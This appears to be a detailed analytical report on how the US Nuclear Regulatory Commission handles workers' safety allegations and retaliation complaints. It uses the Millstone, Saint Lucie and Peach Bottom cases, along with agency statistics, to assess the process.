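NRC staff may share an alleger's name within the agency only with people who need it. They keep it out of the tracking database and, where practical, remove it from documents before passing them to reviewers. The agency usually does not confirm or deny to the company or the public that a particular person is an alleger. Inspectors following up an allegation do not mention it in their reports, and they need a senior official's approval to tell the company that an allegation prompted the inspection.

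Staff must explain the limits of this protection to every alleger. The NRC may disclose a name to deal with an overriding safety issue, comply with a court order or the Freedom of Information Act, inform Congress or another government agency, or support an enforcement hearing or a wrongdoing investigation. It may also disclose the name if the alleger's own actions have defeated the purpose of keeping it secret, or if the agency needs to release it and the alleger doesn't object. When the NRC investigates a retaliation complaint, it always tells the employer who made it, because it can't investigate how a worker was treated without identifying the worker.

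A person who won't talk on those terms can ask to become a confidential source under a signed agreement. The NRC grants this status only when it needs the information or the circumstances are unusual, and never for a retaliation complaint. Staff may then send letters in plain envelopes and drive to meetings in rental cars. A court, Congress or the NRC's commissioners can still require staff to disclose the source's name.

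These rules protect the alleger's name, but managers may still work out who the alleger is. If only one engineer at a plant has complained about a particular pump, managers will suspect that engineer when the NRC asks a detailed question about it. The first condition against asking the company exists for this reason, but an inspector's sudden request for the pump's records could also give the alleger away.

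### What dates from after Millstone

The basic process was already in the 1990 procedures. Other parts came later, though not always because of Millstone.

| Feature | Date | Connection with Millstone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on allegations that arrive late in a licensing decision | March 1985 | Earlier |
| Current policy on protecting allegers' identities | April 1996 | Five months after Unit 1 stopped, but the directive gives no link |
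| Policy on workers' freedom to raise concerns | May 1996 | The same |
| Analysis of allegation trends in time for twice-yearly plant reviews | NRC staff proposed it in early 1997 | Direct |
| Changes following a case about inattentive security officers | November 2010 | A different case |
| Guidance on letters to companies about a chilling effect | March 2012 | None stated |

The 1994 review of how the NRC protected allegers probably influenced the two 1996 policies more than Millstone did. The policies came out soon after TIME's cover story, but before the Millstone reviewers discussed even their preliminary findings.

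Thompson proposed the trend analysis in response to the Millstone review. The official who runs the allegation programme now gives the regional offices an analysis before their mid-cycle and end-of-cycle reviews. Managers must also tell resident inspectors about open allegations and past trends at their plant. This requirement addresses a weakness the Millstone case exposed, but may not have been adopted because of it.

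Later cases also changed the process. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2010) was the first revision since February 1999 and drew on a review of how the agency had handled allegations about the security officers. In the next revision, the NRC added guidance from 2011 on late allegations and from 2012 on chilling effect letters. The 2024 version mostly added interim guidance on efficiency, drug and alcohol violations, and electronic files.

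### Galatis's concern, day by day

It is unclear when Galatis first contacted the NRC, so this example starts on 6 May 1994, when the Office of Investigations opened its case. Suppose he telephoned an inspector that day and made four claims that in reality came up at different times: that Unit 1 was putting more heat into its pool than the safety analysis allowed, that managers knew this and had delayed reporting it, that the company was harassing him, and that NRC staff had known about the full-core offloads for years.

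| Date | Under the 2024 rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 1994 (day 5) | The coordinator has the allegation | The investigators' case was open |
| 5 June 1994 (day 30) | The board has met and Galatis has a letter | According to TIME, Galatis waited four months to hear from an investigator |
| Early November 1994 | Galatis receives a status letter and the board meets again | The case was still open |
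| March and July 1995 | The board meets twice more | The company applied for its amendment on 28 July |
| Late September 1995 | Licensing staff receive an assessment of any unresolved concern | The petition was pending |
| Early November 1995 | The board meets for the fifth time | The NRC granted the amendment on 9 November |

During the first call, the inspector would ask for Galatis's name, explain how far the NRC could protect it, and refuse to take anything off the record. The inspector's supervisor and the coordinator would then decide whether this was an overriding safety issue. They would probably decide it was not, because the operators had apparently finished unloading fuel for that year's refuelling and the company did not plan to unload the core again until October 1995. If they did treat it as urgent, the company would hear about it within days, even if that put Galatis at risk.

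Speed has improved most clearly in the written reply. Galatis could also get a meeting more easily today than in 1995, when Andersen would not see him. Under the current handbook, staff should make every effort to arrange an interview if an alleger asks for one, and the agency can pay for the travel.

At its first meeting, the board would deal with the claims separately. It would discuss the managers' conduct and the harassment with the Office of Investigations, though it might first offer mediation for the harassment claim. For the fuel pool, it would probably choose an inspection, with help from headquarters on what the safety analysis required. An inspector could search the operators' logs, as Galatis later did, and compare them with the 250-hour wait in that analysis. Because full-core offloads were common, the coordinator should also alert other offices, and that alert might have led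 the NRC to survey other plants before the end of 1995.

### Could the board still have asked the company?

Three of the four conditions would have counted against a request for information. After two years of argument inside the company, even a carefully worded letter would have identified Galatis. The agency was investigating possible wrongdoing. The allegation also accused senior managers of delay, and one of them, the director of nuclear licensing, would have been a natural recipient of the letter.

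The board could have asked anyway. Galatis might have agreed, since his managers already knew his views, though they might not have known that he had gone to the NRC. The board could also have asked for something narrower, such as the pool's heat calculations or the procedures for unloading fuel. The handbook allows such requests for background information even in a wrongdoing case, although staff should normally try to get it from the alleger, an inspection or the investigators first.

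A request might even have helped Galatis, because the company would have had to explain how independent its reviewers were, and its outside consultants had already agreed with him. But if the company had left out the early offloads again, as it did in its 1993 event report, NRC staff would not have found them by checking the documents the company cited and would have had to look at the logs.

Staff might also have closed the technical concern too early. The board could have decided in June that the non-cited violation of April 1994 had settled it, leaving only the question of wrongdoing. The board would then no longer have had to revisit the case at six months, though Galatis could have forced another meeting by objecting to the result.

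If the technical question had stayed open, the current rules would have helped him more than the 1990 rules, because the board now reviews such a case again even while an investigation continues. The board would have met four times by the time the company applied for its amendment.

### The amendment and the petition

Section II.P of the handbook covers allegations that could affect a pending licence, certificate or operational decision. It doesn't mention amendments, but an amendment is a licensing decision. The NRC separately requires its offices to review any allegation related to a proposed licensing action.

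Staff first decide whether the allegation is material, meaning it bears on a finding they must make before granting the request. If it is, they consider how likely it is to be true and how much it would matter, then decide whether they can make the finding anyway. If they don't expect to resolve a concern in time, they assess its safety significance and recommend whether to delay or restrict the approval. Where possible, the licensing office should have this assessment at least 30 working days before the company expects to be ready. If the company expected to be ready in early November 1995, the assessment would be due in late September.

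Under the current rules, staff would have treated Galatis's concern as two claims. His claim that the pool could not safely take a full core was material, because the amendment would allow the company to put one there. His claim that the company had broken the rules in earlier outages was probably not material, since the amendment relied on new equipment and procedures. Staff could therefore have checked the new calculations, approved the amendment and dealt with the alleged violations later, much as they did in 1995. The current rules would have required them to put their reasons in writing, but not to delay the approval.

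Today the office handling an allegation must also consider whether to recommend telling the officials in charge of any related hearing. Under that rule, Galatis's evidence could have reached the licensing board for the amendment, whose members were not the staff reviewing the company's request.

Galatis's petition of August 1995 would still follow a separate route, because the NRC doesn't treat 2.206 petitions as allegations. Filing it would not close the allegation he had already made, and the coordinator would answer the project manager's questions about where the two overlapped. The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016) covers concerns that staff receive after the petition process has rejected them. Galatis had asked the NRC to refuse the amendment, and it rejected that request. Today the safety concern behind the request might come back to staff as an allegation, which they could consider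 under section II.P.

Galatis would lose some protection by going public. The NRC can treat someone who has spoken to the press or held a press conference as a "widely known" alleger. It may then release the person's name in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, after making reasonable efforts to tell them.

### The claim that NRC staff knew

The board would not discuss Galatis's fourth claim, because the NRC handbook sends suspected misconduct by agency employees to the Inspector General. Staff must keep such a claim out of the tracking database and the board meeting, and remove or black out any records about it in the allegation file. This lets investigators question NRC employees before their managers have discussed the matter.

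But this rule could also deprive the board of useful evidence. What the site inspectors knew about the full-core offloads would help the board work out how long the practice had gone on and whom to ask about it. Staff can black out part of a document, so a careful coordinator could keep that information in the file and send on only the accusation. In Galatis's case the two would be hard to separate, because he alleged that the staff had known and done nothing.

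The board's chair would also come from the regional office or the reactor office, and employees of both had known about the offloads. The handbook discourages staff from sending an allegation to company managers implicated in it, but has no matching rule for board members whose own office may be at fault.

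## How does the NRC investigate wrongdoing and retaliation?

The NRC's Office of Investigations now finishes investigations of suspected wrongdoing and retaliation within a year, about half the time it spent on Millstone Unit 1. The agency's record on retaliation is harder to judge. It normally offers mediation before it investigates, and by the end of April 2025 it had closed only a few of the stronger retaliation complaints from 2024, mostly after the workers withdrew them. When workers throughout a department are afraid to speak up, the agency has to rely largely on inspection and persuasion.

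### How a case reaches the investigators

The NRC defines wrongdoing as a wilful violation of its requirements, whether deliberate or through careless disregard. An honest mistake is not wrongdoing, however serious the result. The NRC handbook's examples include intentionally violating a required safety procedure and knowingly supplying a counterfeit part.

Companies licensed by the NRC reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024, according to the agency's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for that year. Others come from workers, members of the public and NRC inspectors. NRC staff must promptly tell the investigators about anything that could involve wrongdoing, and must look for signs of it even when the alleger has not suggested it. The investigators can also open a case on their own initiative.

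Usually, though, the Allegation Review Board decides whether to ask for an investigation. Staff should give the board a draft of the violation notice that the company might receive, identifying the regulation someone may have wilfully broken. If the claim is too vague for that, staff first ask the alleger for more details. They can also get an investigator to help with interviews, which the NRC calls an "assist to staff."

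The board gives each investigation a high, normal or low priority. Travers (1998), in *Allegation Guidance Memorandum 98 02*, set out what made a retaliation case high priority in the years after Millstone. A case qualified if any of these applied:

- the worker had taken a safety or regulatory concern directly to the NRC
- a middle manager or someone more senior was responsible
- the worker's concern, if true, would affect whether safety or security equipment could do its job
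- the retaliation appeared especially blatant

Managers can change the priority later, and the NRC's executive director settles disputes that nobody below can resolve. In September 2025 the staff proposed widening the definition of low priority to include concerns more than five years old (Benney, 2025, *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*). The change would save effort on violations the NRC can no longer fine. But most of the early offloads at Unit 1 were probably more than five years old when investigators opened their case in 1994, and they mattered partly because they showed a long-standing habit.

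NRC investigators start with a 90-day preliminary phase. They continue if the alleged events, assuming they happened, probably resulted from wrongdoing and the case merits its assigned priority. They can stop if the events would have broken no rule or if the case doesn't justify the resources. If they stop, the technical staff take the matter back and can still inspect the plant or take enforcement action.

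If the investigators substantiate wrongdoing, they inform the Department of Justice and support any criminal prosecution it brings. The NRC's enforcement staff handle civil penalties and coordinate with the prosecutors.

### What the office did in 2025

According to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the office's agents are experienced federal criminal investigators. Agents in the regions report to the office's headquarters, which gives them some distance from the regional managers who oversee the plants. The office handled 137 cases that year, including 100 investigations and 37 assists to staff.

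| Type of case | Opened in fiscal 2025 | Closed in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation ("discrimination") | 23 | 25 |
| False statements to the NRC | 11 | 10 |
| Other violations | 22 | 27 |
| Assists to staff | 34 | 36 |

Each of the 62 investigations the office closed took 12 months or less, when its target was to finish 90% in that time. Its Unit 1 case had stayed open for nearly 23 months. The number of new retaliation investigations rose from 11 in fiscal 2021 to 23 in fiscal 2025.

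The 12-month figure covers only the investigation. After investigators closed the Unit 1 case, the NRC took another three years to issue the violations. NRC staff had yet to decide what to do about three of the five cases the office described in its 2025 report.

The office also reported that it had gathered enough evidence to reach a conclusion in all 62 investigations, but it didn't report how many allegations it had substantiated. Its annual quality review of 20 closed cases found nothing that compromised its professional standards. The office's own senior staff carried out that review, so it's modest evidence of the investigations' quality.

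In one of the five cases, investigators found that a senior reactor operator had deliberately submitted inaccurate documents to a plant's system for recording faults. The NRC identified six apparent violations, three of them involving wrongdoing. The company accepted a confirmatory order after mediation, and two former operators also received violation notices. At another plant, trainee operators had allegedly signed for watches they hadn't completed. Investigators did not substantiate deliberate falsification but found that people there widely misunderstood the requirements.

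None of the five cases concerned retaliation, although retaliation accounted for 25 of the 62 completed investigations. The office may have chosen the cases for other reasons, but the report doesn't show what a successful retaliation case looks like.

### Two routes for a worker who faces retaliation

The NRC can penalise a company for retaliation, but only the Department of Labor can order it to reinstate the worker or pay lost wages. To seek these remedies under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, a worker must file a written complaint with the department within 180 days of the retaliation, or of receiving notice of it.

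Neither an NRC investigation nor mediation through the NRC extends the deadline for filing a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. An investigation can take up to a year, so a worker who waits for the result before filing may miss the deadline. NRC staff must explain this to workers who report retaliation.

The NRC and the Labor Department can each reach their own conclusion. In 1998 Travers told the boards to let the Labor Department go first if it was already investigating. This didn't apply if the retaliation was especially serious, if either agency had found the company guilty of retaliation in the previous 24 months, or if the plant's work environment seemed to be getting worse. Under the current rules, the NRC tells workers that it may finish its investigation before the Labor Department does and act independently.

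The NRC handles the original safety concern separately from the job dispute. If it learns from the Labor Department about a worker who has not contacted the NRC, staff obtain the complaint, open an allegation and contact the worker. Otherwise, the Labor Department might resolve the job dispute without anyone examining the safety concern.

### What a worker has to show first

The NRC does not investigate every claim of retaliation. The worker must first present facts that make retaliation a reasonable inference, which lawyers call a prima facie showing. The NRC requires four elements:

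1. The worker engaged in protected activity, such as reporting a safety concern.
2. The employer took an adverse action against the worker.
3. The people responsible for that action knew about the protected activity.
4. The protected activity was at least part of the reason for the action.

Besides dismissal, an adverse action can be a missed routine pay rise, a worse appraisal, a transfer to a less desirable post or a verbal counselling session.

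George Betancourt's experience at Millstone shows how the test works. His testimony to an NRC inspector was protected activity, and the meeting with human resources he described, less than a week later, might count as counselling. The timing suggests a connection, but he would have needed facts indicating the people responsible for the meeting knew he had testified. A worker often doesn't know who told whom, so the third element may be hard to show even when retaliation took place.

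To apply the test, investigators have to ask managers what they knew about the worker, so the NRC names the worker to the employer when it investigates. A worker whose identity the NRC had been protecting gives up that protection by pursuing the complaint.

### The offer of mediation

When a worker has made the showing, the board normally offers mediation before it asks for an investigation. A neutral mediator helps the worker and the current or former employer negotiate. The process is voluntary, and either side can leave. If the talks fail or the employer doesn't respond to the offer, the board asks the Office of Investigations to investigate. If the worker doesn't respond, the board considers closing the complaint.

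If the worker and the company settle, the NRC does not investigate the retaliation or penalise the company. NRC lawyers first check that the agreement does not restrict the worker's right to raise safety concerns. The same applies to settlements reached through a company's own mediation programme.

The NRC says it offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and eight of those offers led to an agreement to mediate. By mid-April 2025 one of those eight cases had settled and two remained open, so the other five had apparently ended without a settlement. Historically, according to the NRC, about half of mediated cases have settled.

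The NRC argues that mediation can limit a dispute's damage to the work environment faster than an investigation can. Mediation can also serve the worker better, because even a successful NRC investigation brings no back pay, while a settlement can include money, a new post or a corrected appraisal, and spares the worker months of questioning by both sides.

The main argument against mediation is that it resolves a complaint without establishing whether the manager retaliated. The company faces no penalty, and colleagues who saw the worker punished may never learn that the worker got a remedy. A company could settle one complaint after another and treat the payments as a cost of doing business.

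The NRC has some protection against this. It still examines the technical concern, and under the 1998 guidance, boards were supposed to consider a plant's history of settlements when deciding how to handle a new complaint. But under the current rules, the NRC should rarely make exceptions to offering mediation, and any exception needs approval from the director of the Office of Enforcement. That makes sense for an isolated quarrel between a worker and a supervisor, but less sense at a plant with a run of similar complaints, where an official finding would be most useful.

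### What happened to the complaints from 2024

Workers complained about retaliation more than about any other subject in 2024. They made the initial showing in 41% of the concerns about retaliation at reactors, up slightly from 39% in 2023. In the other 59%, some workers may have suffered retaliation but been unable to show who knew about the concerns they had raised.

By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation concern from 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still under investigation or in mediation. The NRC had closed only 26% of them. In 83% of those closed cases, the worker was offered mediation or an investigation but withdrew before the agency reached a conclusion.

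The 83% is the share of closed cases that workers withdrew, not the share of all retaliation complaints. Multiplying the two percentages shows that workers withdrew about 22% of the complaints that had made the showing. The cases that close early are also unrepresentative, because a worker can withdraw in a day while an investigation may last a year. Withdrawals should make up a smaller share of closed cases as the investigators finish their work.

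The numbers are probably very small as well. The NRC gave only percentages, but they would fit 23 complaints, of which it had closed six, five of them by withdrawal. These inferred counts are consistent with the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, whose main table lists 88 complaints that made the showing between January 2022 and June 2026, or about 20 a year. Twelve of the 88 came from the newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

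The NRC did not report why the workers withdrew. Some may have found another job or reached a private agreement, which could have been a good result for them. Others may have decided that their evidence was weak, or that they did not want their employer to know they had gone to the NRC. These explanations have different implications for safety, and a regulator would have to ask the workers to find out whether its process was discouraging them.

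Withdrawals can also make the record look cleaner than it is. The NRC received six retaliation concerns about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2024 and said all were "closed and unsubstantiated." But a third of the workers involved had decided not to pursue theirs, so in those cases "unsubstantiated" can't mean that investigators examined the complaint and found nothing to support it.

### When the problem is the whole workplace

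Workers may keep quiet even if no one has punished them, perhaps because they saw what happened to a colleague or heard a manager complain about people who cause delays. The NRC calls it a "chilling effect" when an event or decision makes people think the company discourages safety concerns, and a "chilled work environment" when the problem affects a group, such as a shift or a department.

The NRC's 1996 policy on the safety-conscious work environment isn't an enforceable regulation, so the agency looks for a chilling effect mainly by interviewing workers and watching for unusual numbers of allegations. It counts allegations from current and former employees, contractors and anonymous sources at each site, then looks more closely at sites well above the national median. Larger sites have a higher threshold because more people work there. In 2024 the median was three allegations, and a site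 with two reactors got a closer look if it had more than nine. Two such sites exceeded that number, Saint Lucie with 20 and Quad Cities in Illinois with 11.

A high number of allegations is only a reason to investigate. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people in late 2024 and concluded that workers felt able to raise concerns.

If the NRC decides that a work environment is chilled and needs correcting, it typically sends the company a chilling-effect letter to make sure the company is taking suitable steps to encourage workers to speak up. It may also write to a company after the Labor Department or a court has found retaliation, to ask what the company is doing to reassure other employees. The NRC sent neither kind of letter in 2024.

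The NRC has stronger measures for a company with several open retaliation complaints and a poor record. The 1998 guidance listed a meeting with the company's management, an independent evaluation and an order for outside oversight like the one at Millstone. NRC staff had to consult the commissioners before ordering a company to survey its workers or hire an overseer.

### Saint Lucie

Florida Power & Light runs the two reactors at Saint Lucie. The NRC received 20 allegations from people at the site in 2024, up from four the year before. They included ten concerns about a chilling effect, nearly all from the company's own employees.

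In an inspection that ended on 28 June 2024, the NRC interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They said they felt free to raise concerns, though most were hesitant to use the company's employee concerns programme. In a separate evaluation, a team led by a safety culture specialist interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, whose staff run the reactors. The team concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment. Most operators would not raise a nuclear safety concern through their chain of command.

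NRC spokesman Dave Gasperson said the problem was not plant-wide, pointing to the results from the other four departments, according to Straight Arrow's *Florida nuclear plant workers feared retaliation over safety concerns*. But the NRC had interviewed an average of only three people in each, and about a fifth of the concerns it received that year involved the chemistry department. The evidence that the operations department was chilled is much stronger than the evidence that the other four were not.

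Gasperson also said that the company had identified the safety culture concerns first. That may be why the NRC did not send a chilling-effect letter, although its annual report gave no reason. The company said inspectors had cited no formal violations because it was already correcting the problems, according to *Florida nuclear plant workers were too afraid to report safety concerns*, a newspaper report. But even if the company had responded slowly, the NRC had no regulation under which to cite it for a chilled environment.

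The individual complaints gave the NRC no firmer basis for a penalty. Saint Lucie does not appear in the NRC's table of retaliation complaints that made the initial showing, so the agency found no worker there who could meet the four-part test, even though it found that most operators in one department were unwilling to go to their managers. A regulator that relied only on retaliation cases would have missed this problem.

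Inspectors reviewed the company's corrective actions in December 2024 and returned in March 2025, when they interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and studied two independent assessments of the plant's safety culture. They found no new problems, and Gasperson said the plant had taken "clear, measurable steps" to improve. The results are encouraging, but the NRC did not report how many operators would now take a concern to their managers, which was the measure that had revealed the problem.

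The public could learn little of this from the NRC's ratings. The agency concluded that Saint Lucie operated safely throughout 2024 (NRC, 2025) and 2025 (NRC, 2026). The company said both reactors had a green rating, the best available. Edwin Lyman of UCS told the newspaper that the NRC discourages inspectors from escalating their findings, which makes green ratings less meaningful. His criticism concerns ratings in general. A plant can run safely while its operators are afraid to speak, but their silence deprives the company and the NRC of some of the information they need to judge its safety.

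In April 2026, FPL (2026) announced that the NRC had renewed the licences for the two reactors, which can now run until 2056 and 2063.

The NRC found the chilled department during a team inspection of how the plant identifies and fixes its problems. These inspections normally take place every two years. Benney reported that in September 2025 the staff planned to stop doing them routinely, use them only when certain warning signs appeared, and expand smaller annual checks to compensate. The change needed the commissioners' approval. Industry representatives at the same meeting cited a recommendation to stop inspecting the work environment altogether, on the grounds that no regulation covers it.

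One of the proposed warning signs was a recurring work-environment problem that the NRC's regional office doubted the company was fixing, but inspectors could use that sign only if they already knew about the problem. At Saint Lucie they had some evidence, because workers had begun sending the NRC concerns about a chilling effect in the first quarter of 2024, months before the inspection ended. At a plant where workers were also afraid to contact the NRC, the routine visit might be the only way to discover the problem.

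## How well does the NRC's process work?

The NRC counts the allegations it receives and the share it confirms, but it can't tell from either number how many valid concerns its staff miss. The best evidence of missed concerns comes from the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In 2007 the agency passed a report of sleeping guards to the plant's owner, accepted the owner's answer that it had found no problem, and closed the file. Nineteen days later, a television reporter called to say he had video of the guards sleeping. The NRC then tightened its rules, but it still asks companies to examine allegations about themselves. In 2026 it planned to break up the office that ran the allegation programme and to inspect plants less.

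### How many allegations, and how many the NRC confirms

According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report, Calendar Year 2024*, the agency received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024. The number had been falling since 2015 but began to rise in 2021, reaching 268 in 2023 and 261 in 2024. An allegation usually contains one to three concerns.

These totals cover reactors, their suppliers, and companies that process or use nuclear materials. They exclude most complaints about materials in the 39 states that regulate many of those materials themselves, because the NRC passes these complaints to the states.

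In those five years, the NRC substantiated between 18% and 26% of reactor allegations. The rate was highest in 2023 and fell to 18% in 2024. The rate for materials allegations fell from 56% to 39% over the same two years, though some of the 2024 cases were still open. The NRC didn't explain why it substantiates a larger share of materials allegations. One possible reason is that many of them are about radioactive products sold online, which staff can check by looking at the listing. Reactor workers most often allege retaliation, which is much harder to prove.

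When the NRC updated its *Allegations Annual Reports* page in July 2025, the latest report was for 2024, but the agency also publishes running tables for each site. The site totals in *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* add up to 737 allegations about operating reactors between January 2022 and June 2026. *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* lists 81 of these as still under evaluation. At the Clinton plant in Illinois, the open cases came from three different years, and at least two had been open since 2024 or earlier.

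The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* counts 129 allegations that the agency confirmed and acted on, for example by citing a violation or issuing an order. That is about a fifth of the 656 closed cases. The full substantiation rate must be at least as high, because the NRC keeps a separate table of all substantiated allegations, including those that led to no regulatory response.

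The rate varies widely between plants. The NRC confirmed and acted on 11 of 20 allegations from River Bend in Louisiana, but only 1 of 19 from Palo Verde in Arizona, where four were still open. River Bend may have had more real problems, or several workers may have reported the same problem. The NRC warns that a single regulatory action can count towards several allegations.

### What a substantiation rate leaves out

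A rate of about a fifth shows that taking workers' concerns seriously turns up real problems. The NRC took regulatory action on those 129 allegations, though its inspectors might have found some of the faults anyway.

The rate doesn't show how good the NRC is at finding out whether an allegation is true. Suppose v is the share of allegations that are valid, and d is the share of valid allegations that the agency manages to confirm. If it never confirms a false one, the substantiation rate is

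s = v × d

If the NRC confirmed 20 of every 100 allegations, it may have caught every valid one, or 40 may have been valid and it missed half of them. To find out which, someone would have to reinvestigate a sample of closed cases.

The calculation leaves out concerns that workers never raise. Peach Bottom produced only three allegations between January 2022 and June 2026. Its workers may have had little to complain about, or they may have preferred to keep quiet.

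The annual rate also mixes different kinds of reports. Some come from companies reporting suspected wrongdoing by their own staff, often after an internal investigation, and these are probably easier to confirm than an anonymous phone call. The rate gives a missing signature the same weight as a broken safety pump, and it can leave out accurate reports of events that broke no requirement.

The NRC concluded in its 2024 report that the programme "continues to serve as an effective tool" for monitoring whether workers feel free to speak, and that overall they do. It based these conclusions on inspections and allegation trends. The inspections are better evidence, because a rise or fall in allegations is ambiguous on its own.

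### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007 the NRC's resident inspectors at Peach Bottom received a letter from a former security manager, whom the Washington Examiner's *Critics* identifies as John Jasinski. He had worked for Wackenhut, which supplied the guards to Exelon, the plant's licensee. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed the letter's contents and the agency's response.

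Jasinski said that guards were so tired from overtime and 12-hour shifts that they took naps of ten minutes or more in the plant's armoured watchtowers and elsewhere. Colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. He said the guards were afraid to complain, and that both Exelon and the NRC knew what was happening. He suggested catching the sleepers covertly, for example with cameras in the towers and in the staging area, where guards wait between posts. He asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell either company about the letter.

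The regional office's Allegation Review Board met on 29 March, two days after the letter reached the region, and again on 11 April. An engineer had looked up the plant's history and found three complaints from 2005, about overtime, retaliation and guards sleeping in the towers. The NRC had not substantiated any of them. In an email that the NRC later released, the engineer called Jasinski's letter "inconsistent with itself," because it said both that guards had seen others asleep in the towers and that the sleepers hid out of sight. Both could be true on different nights, but nobody asked Jasinski about it.

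The board decided that the matter posed no immediate safety problem and chose to ask Exelon to look into it. The Office of Investigations declined to take up the claim that managers knew about the sleeping. According to the NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), it declined because Jasinski had provided no specifics and had accused managers of doing too little about the problem, whereas investigators would have pursued a claim that managers had done nothing.

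The board's use of the earlier complaints shows how missing one concern can lead to missing others. Staff counted it against the new allegation that earlier ones had not been substantiated, although allegations would also go unsubstantiated if guards covered for each other. The engineer told the Inspector General's investigators that he might have been less sensitive to the letter because Jasinski had raised unsubstantiated issues before. Those earlier issues had nothing to do with sleeping or fatigue.

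The NRC wrote to Exelon on 30 April but left out the detail about guards waking each other for radio checks and the suggestion to watch the staging area. Exelon assigned two investigators from its corporate staff, who interviewed five managers and nine guards, reviewed working hours and read reports in the company's systems for raising concerns. They concentrated on the towers and never visited the staging area. They told the NRC on 30 May that they had found nothing to support the allegation.

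An NRC security inspector doubted part of this answer. He thought supervisors would struggle to surprise a guard in a tower, so their visits were unlikely to catch anyone asleep. He phoned the plant to ask how the radio checks worked, was satisfied, and recommended closing the case. The NRC closed it on 22 August.

The call from WCBS, a New York television station, came on 10 September. The reporter gave less detail than Jasinski had, but the board met that day and judged the matter a potentially significant safety issue. On four occasions between March and August, a guard had filmed colleagues sleeping in the ready room, which Jasinski had called the staging area. The footage showed ten guards, all from one team. NRC inspectors concluded that the sleeping had weakened parts of the plant's defences but not significantly degraded its overall security.

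Exelon dropped Wackenhut and took over the guarding itself, but it did not rehire Kerry Beal, the guard who had made the video. In January 2009 the NRC proposed a $65,000 fine, which POGO's senior investigator thought too small to deter anyone (Stockton, in *Peter Stockton's comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference seminar*). Nobody had filmed the towers, but the agency conceded that the video had shown Jasinski's allegation to be valid "in part."

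Publicity had a much clearer effect here than at Millstone. Two similar claims about the same guards reached the same regional office within six months, and staff treated only the one from a television reporter as urgent. The reporter said he had a video, which was a good reason to take him more seriously. But the NRC had not seen it when the board met.

### Would a better inquiry have caught them?

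Two reviews of the case reached different conclusions. The NRC's own team found that staff had followed the rules for two of Jasinski's three concerns. On the third, that managers knew and did too little, it said the staff should have examined Exelon's answer more thoroughly. The Inspector General's office was harsher. It found that two of the three concerns were allegations against Exelon's management, so under the rules then in force the NRC should not have sent them to Exelon. It also found that the agency had done almost nothing to check Exelon's answer, apart from one phone call.

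The Inspector General had the stronger argument about the referral, because fear of retaliation by Exelon managers is a complaint about those managers. His office was also further removed from the events than the NRC team, whose supervisor was a deputy administrator of the region that had handled the allegation. The two people who did the team's work, however, had played no part in the case.

The NRC team doubted that a more thorough review would have changed the result. Its best evidence is that guards from the security team on the video still denied knowing about any sleeping when NRC inspectors interviewed them in September. The agency was also reluctant to spy on armed guards, who might react dangerously if startled.

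However, the agency had passed up several easier opportunities to check the allegation. Jasinski said that if the NRC had contacted him, he could have named guards who would confirm his account. Four NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection at Peach Bottom on the day the agency wrote to Exelon, but nobody asked them to look for sleeping guards. Exelon interviewed nine guards, but none came from the team on the video, which was off duty during the interviews.

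The behavior of the guard who filmed his colleagues is the strongest evidence that a better inquiry could have worked. When Exelon's investigators confronted him in September, he ended the interview and refused to answer questions without the NRC present. He contacted the NRC himself around the same time. He might have told the company nothing even if it had interviewed him in May, but he might have talked to an NRC inspector.

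### Should companies investigate themselves?

The watchdog group POGO, which had criticised the NRC in the 1990s, wrote to the agency's chairman after the broadcasts began and gave the Inspector General a copy of Jasinski's letter (POGO, 2007). The case led to a wider argument about the NRC's requests for information from licensees. At the time, the agency told its staff to send companies "as many allegations as possible."

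In a letter to the official in charge of the allegation programme, POGO proposed replacing this with "as few allegations as possible." It argued that workers go to the NRC because they want the regulator to act, often after their employer has failed to or because they fear retaliation. A company that investigates its own managers has a conflict of interest and cannot compel testimony, whereas the NRC can issue subpoenas. POGO also thought that the NRC could better protect workers' identities by investigating allegations itself, and that this would reduce the guards' suspicion that the agency was under the industry's influence. It accepted that the company should be involved when there was an immediate danger, and that its proposal would cost the NRC more.

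The NRC argued, as it does today, that it should ask companies about allegations because they are responsible for safety and have ready access to the plant. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report, Calendar Year 2008*, the agency had historically handled about 40% of allegations this way. The security inspector also gave the Inspector General's investigators a practical reason, saying the NRC did not have the resources to routinely inspect whether companies' answers were correct.

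The strength of these arguments depends on the allegation. If a worker says that a valve leaks, the company's engineers can probably check fastest, and an NRC inspector can look at the valve afterwards. POGO's argument is much stronger when the complaint is about what people do when no inspector is present, or what managers know, because the only witnesses are employees who depend on the company for their jobs, as the Peach Bottom guards did.

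POGO's point about identity is weaker, because an inspection can also reveal who complained. At a public meeting in February 2009, the NRC asked whether a letter to the company was any more likely to do so than an inspection.

### What the NRC changed afterwards

The NRC issued interim rules, presented most of them at that meeting, and made them permanent in its 2010 revision of the directive. In its slides, the NRC (2009) paired its changes with the problems they were meant to fix. The last change in the table comes from the 2010 directive.

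| At Peach Bottom | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Staff honoured Jasinski's request not to contact him | Contact allegers who leave their details, even if they ask for no further contact |
| Exelon's investigators had only a vague description of where to look | The company must call the NRC at the start to agree on the scope |
| Exelon did not explain how it had chosen whom to interview | The company must justify its choice and supply the questions |
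| Staff accepted the answer after one phone call | Staff use a checklist and verify parts of the answer independently |
| Visiting security inspectors had no instruction to look for the problem | Managers tell inspectors about open allegations in the areas they will inspect |

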